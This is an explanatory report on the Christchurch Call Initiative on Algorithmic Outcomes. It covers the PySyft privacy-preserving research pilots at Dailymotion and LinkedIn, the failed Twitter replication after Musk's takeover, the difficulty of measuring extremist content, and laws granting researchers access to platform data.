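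### The study that outsiders were to repeat

The study compared users of Twitter's personalised feed with the control group that still saw the newest tweets first. Knott and colleagues call it a very large A/B test, the industry's name for a randomised comparison.

Huszár and colleagues grouped politicians' tweets by party in several countries, and grouped tweets that linked to US news outlets by the outlet's political leaning. They then measured the amplification of each group.

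Users with the personalised feed were often more than twice as likely to see political tweets as users without it. The system amplified right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones in every country studied except Germany, and in the United States it amplified partisan news more than centrist news.

The results for extreme politicians were more reassuring. Where there were enough far-left or far-right politicians to study, the system generally amplified them less than moderates. Knott and colleagues warn that this average could hide a strong effect on a few people. Suppose each group has 1,000 users, and everyone in the control group sees one extreme tweet. In the personalised group, 990 people also see one, but the other ten see 11 each. The total rises from 1,000 to 1,100, an amplification of only 10%, even though those ten people see 11 times as much extreme material as they would without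 personalisation.

A replication would have let the partners check PySyft's answer against results that Twitter had already published. They had no published result to check against at Dailymotion or LinkedIn. The replication would also have led naturally to the Initiative's original question, because Huszár and colleagues wrote that their method could be adapted to hate speech and misinformation, and Knott and colleagues wanted to apply it to extremist content.

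### Musk's purchase and the end of the ethics team

Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter in late October 2022, about five weeks after the Initiative's launch. Staff had expected trouble. Business Insider, summarising a Wired article, reported that the META team published a paper on bias in moderation three weeks before the takeover, using an open-access service to avoid waiting for peer review. Several more papers quickly followed.

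Mass layoffs at Twitter began on the evening of 3 November. Kristian Lum, a member of META, wrote that the company had let go "the entire META team minus one", according to Gizmodo (2022). Joan Deitchman, a senior engineering manager, wrote that the people studying algorithmic amplification and those building the company's ethical AI tools were gone. Twitter did not immediately tell Gizmodo whether any of this work would continue.

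This left the replication without the people who were supposed to run it. The logs may have survived, but PySyft needs someone at the company to load the data and approve the queries.

Twitter did not formally leave the Christchurch Call. The NZ Herald reported speculation that Musk would pull out, but Macron said Musk had confirmed that Twitter would stay. The company nevertheless made research harder. In February 2023 it ended free access to its programming interface, which academics had relied on for public data, and in March it introduced paid tiers, according to The Verge's *Twitter just closed the book on academic research* (2023).

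The replication almost certainly never ran. Beers and Toner mention "similar collaborations with Twitter and LinkedIn" alongside the Dailymotion pilot but describe no Twitter query or result. The UK government's case study lists deployments only at Dailymotion and LinkedIn, and OpenMined names the same two platforms in its summary of the technical report. Beers and Toner may have been referring to the January 2022 partnership with Twitter or to preparatory work that came out of it.

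At the launch, Microsoft had said that it was exploring a test on a second platform, and LinkedIn fit that description. Dailymotion, which the announcement had not mentioned, in effect took Twitter's place.

### The platforms that stayed away

Meta, Google and TikTok's owner ByteDance did not join the Initiative. This was a serious gap, since the Christchurch terrorist had livestreamed on Facebook and cited YouTube as an influence. Ardern answered that once the partners had built the tool, it "could be used across multiple platforms". Rawhiti-Connell replied in *The big three missing from Christchurch Call announcement* that it was unclear whether the absent companies would have to give permission.

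They would, because PySyft runs on a platform's own servers. Ardern's answer showed only that the tool could work elsewhere. A successful pilot might have persuaded other companies to join by showing that the risk was small, but there is little sign that it did. Meta and Google sent nobody to the Christchurch Call's summit in Paris in November 2023, the day before the first phase ended. *Dame Jacinda Ardern's Christchurch Call grows* (Witton, 2023) reports that Macron told the BBC "they don't want to play anymore".

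### Too little extremist content to count

Extremist content is hard to study even on a willing platform, because the platform deletes it when it finds it. Companies raised this problem in 2022, when a working group at the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, discussed the study that Knott and colleagues were proposing. If one in a million impressions in a log the size of LinkedIn's were of extremist content, there would be only 70 to analyse. A comparison of two ranking algorithms would have about 35 impressions for each, and the noise added to protect privacy could easily hide a difference between them.

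Knott and colleagues suggested two ways around this. The first was to use stored logs from past A/B tests. Moderators often identify extremist content only after people have seen it, so an old log may record who saw an item, and what they did next, before the platform removed it. This works only if the company keeps those logs and can still match them to the items. The sample would also be unusual, since it would contain only material that the filters initially missed.

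The second was to measure related content, such as hate speech or posts that a platform labels as borderline. Knott and colleagues call such measures "pathway metrics", in contrast to "endpoint metrics", which count engagement with extremist content itself. Borderline content is more common, so the counts would be larger. But a researcher would still need evidence that people who see more borderline content are more likely to move on to extremist content.

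Both methods depend on the platform's labels. The Christchurch Call's civil society advisers pointed out that terrorist and violent extremist content has no standard definition, according to VOX-Pol's *The Christchurch Call Leaders Summit 20 September 2022*. Two companies could therefore report different amounts of extremist content even if they hosted the same videos. Knott and colleagues wanted researchers to talk to the engineers who build the classifiers, because those engineers would know what each label covers.

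The pilots do not appear to have used either method. Dailymotion's suggestiveness score would be a poor pathway metric for extremism because it mixes violent and sexual content.

### Whether to wait for the software

Knott and colleagues supported privacy-enhancing technologies and looked forward to taking part in the Initiative, but they objected to waiting for it. They argued that Huszár and colleagues had already, without new privacy software, produced the kind of evidence they wanted, and that publishing averages over millions of users had revealed nothing about individuals or about how Twitter's algorithm worked.

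They proposed what they called a fact-finding study, in three stages:

1. Outside researchers sign non-disclosure agreements and design the study with the company's engineers. Company lawyers check that it protects users and trade secrets, and managers approve the cost.
2. The researchers register the method and hypothesis in advance, so that the company cannot report only the results it likes. Its engineers then carry out the study with some of the outside researchers embedded in the company.
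3. The two sides publish a scientific paper together.

On most large platforms, the study would compare groups of users who had received different versions of the recommender system. On Twitter, it would reuse Huszár and colleagues' two groups and test whether the groups had different experiences of extremist content.

Knott and colleagues also argued that software could not replace the engineers. A researcher with remote access still has to know which measurements make sense, and an auditor still needs some access to the company's systems. They wanted results quickly because governments were already writing laws on recommender systems.

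Embedding researchers in a company has the same drawbacks as other on-site access, and both sides have to repeat the effort at each new platform. OpenMined argues that the benefit of remote access through PySyft comes after the first study, when many more researchers could do such work.

Axios' *Researchers fight to access Big Tech data* (2023) reports that Facebook gave researchers unprecedented access to its data for major studies of its role in the 2020 US election, which *Science* and *Nature* published in 2023. So a large company could cooperate on a politically sensitive subject without PySyft. But such arrangements were rare. In 2022 Knott and colleagues knew of only one project in which academics were working inside a platform to test changes to its recommender system, a collaboration between Meta and researchers from Toronto and Berkeley.

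PySyft had not yet solved the problem of scale either, since platforms still needed OpenMined's help to use it on private data. If every new platform needs this help, the number of studies depends on how many engineers OpenMined has. OpenMined replied that the software was still under development. It is also free and open-source, so companies could eventually run it themselves. Beers and Toner report that OpenMined later began a trial with Reddit and supported a joint analysis by the national statistical agencies of the United States, Canada and Italy.

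Knott and colleagues were probably right about Twitter. The META team was in place for more than nine months after the OpenMined partnership began, and had stored data and a method it had already used. A study of extremist content during that time would have been difficult, but the results could have outlasted the team. It is less clear that the software held up work elsewhere. The GIFCT working group recommended meetings with individual companies about the fact-finding study, but by November 2022 Knott and colleagues knew of none that had been arranged. The working group had also raised questions about users' consent and what embedded researchers would see.

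### What the partners promised and what they delivered

The first phase was planned to take about nine months, but it ended nearly 14 months after it was announced. The table compares the plan with what the partners had reported by 11 November 2023 or described in later accounts.

| Promised in September 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Build the software | Done |
| Test it on synthetic data | The software included synthetic data, but the partners published no separate test results |
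| Have trusted partners test it on real data | Done, with four researchers at Dailymotion and LinkedIn |
| Show that results are reproducible | No reported replication of an earlier study |
| Let trusted partners replicate Twitter's study | No sign that this happened |
| Remote execution | Used on both platforms |
| Differential privacy | Used at LinkedIn and in at least one analysis at Dailymotion |
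| Federated learning | No reported use |
| Secure multi-party computation | No reported use |

The partners did the engineering they had promised and got real data from two companies, a considerable achievement for a project of this size. The two missing technologies were the ones suited to research across platforms. The same researchers queried Dailymotion and LinkedIn and compared the results, but they did not run a joint calculation on both datasets, so they could not follow people from one service to the other, which a study of how extremist content spreads might require.

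The pilots make it harder for a company to refuse all outside research on grounds of privacy, security or intellectual property. OpenMined drew a much broader conclusion in the UK government's case study, that these "are no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight. Two pilots with willing companies cannot establish that for every platform or every kind of question.

### Access when a platform refuses

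Beers and Toner want legislation for cases where a company refuses, and a safe harbour to protect auditors from lawsuits and account suspensions. Their example of such legislation is the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, proposed in the US Senate in 2021. Under the bill, the National Science Foundation would vet research projects, and social media companies would then have to supply the data. According to Knott and colleagues, the bill did not seem to let researchers run new experiments on users, but access to existing data would be enough for their fact-finding study.

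The European Union has gone further with its Digital Services Act, which lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request internal data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content. The law covers Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, whose owners stayed out of the Initiative. The detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025.

Researchers have still had trouble getting data. Wired's *European Researchers Say Big Tech Is Blocking Access to Their Data* reported complaints that TikTok, X (formerly Twitter) and Meta were hindering them. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

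A right to data also does not guarantee a good experiment. Knott and colleagues examined the Act in 2022 and found that regulators could ask for data from tests a company had already run. They were less sure that regulators could order a new test, though they thought the rules on risk assessment might be broad enough to allow it. OpenMined suggests that platforms could use PySyft to comply with the Act while protecting sensitive data.

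New Zealand has no comparable law. In March 2026 a parliamentary committee that had studied online harm to young people recommended that the government make algorithm transparency mandatory, regulate recommender systems and set up an independent national regulator, according to Scoop's *Select Committee Calls For Online Platform Transparency And Accountability*. "Transparency" here could mean anything from a public explanation of how a feed works to research access like that in the pilots. Campaigners who welcomed the report worried that the government would concentrate on another proposal, a social media ban for young people.

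### Plans for a second phase

The partners wanted to continue after 2023. New Zealand officials proposed a session at that year's Internet Governance Forum, a UN-backed conference, to discuss who should be able to use the tools and under what ethical rules. Their proposal, *The Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes* (Internet Governance Forum, 2023), describes plans for a "global community of practice" that would study radicalisation and test which interventions work.

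Witton reports that the November 2023 summit produced new funding and technical support worth US$1.3 million, at least in pledges, to help turn the Initiative into a global research network. That is close to the planned cost of the first phase, but it is unclear how much of it was cash. In May 2024 New Zealand and France announced a new non-governmental organisation, the Christchurch Call Foundation, to coordinate the Call's work, according to Scoop's *Joint Statement Of Christopher Luxon And Emmanuel Macron*.

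The Initiative's next phase was still only a plan in February 2025, when OpenMined presented the project at the AI Action Summit in Paris. According to OpenMined, the organisers had chosen it as one of 50 projects from 770 submissions. The Paris Peace Forum's project page describes the global network only as something participants "would like" to build in future phases. OpenMined's *Reflections on the 2025 AI Action Summit* reports no new funding, additional platform or start date for the Initiative. The US$1.3 million may have paid for preparatory work, but neither OpenMined nor the Christchurch Call appears to have announced the start of a second round of pilots.
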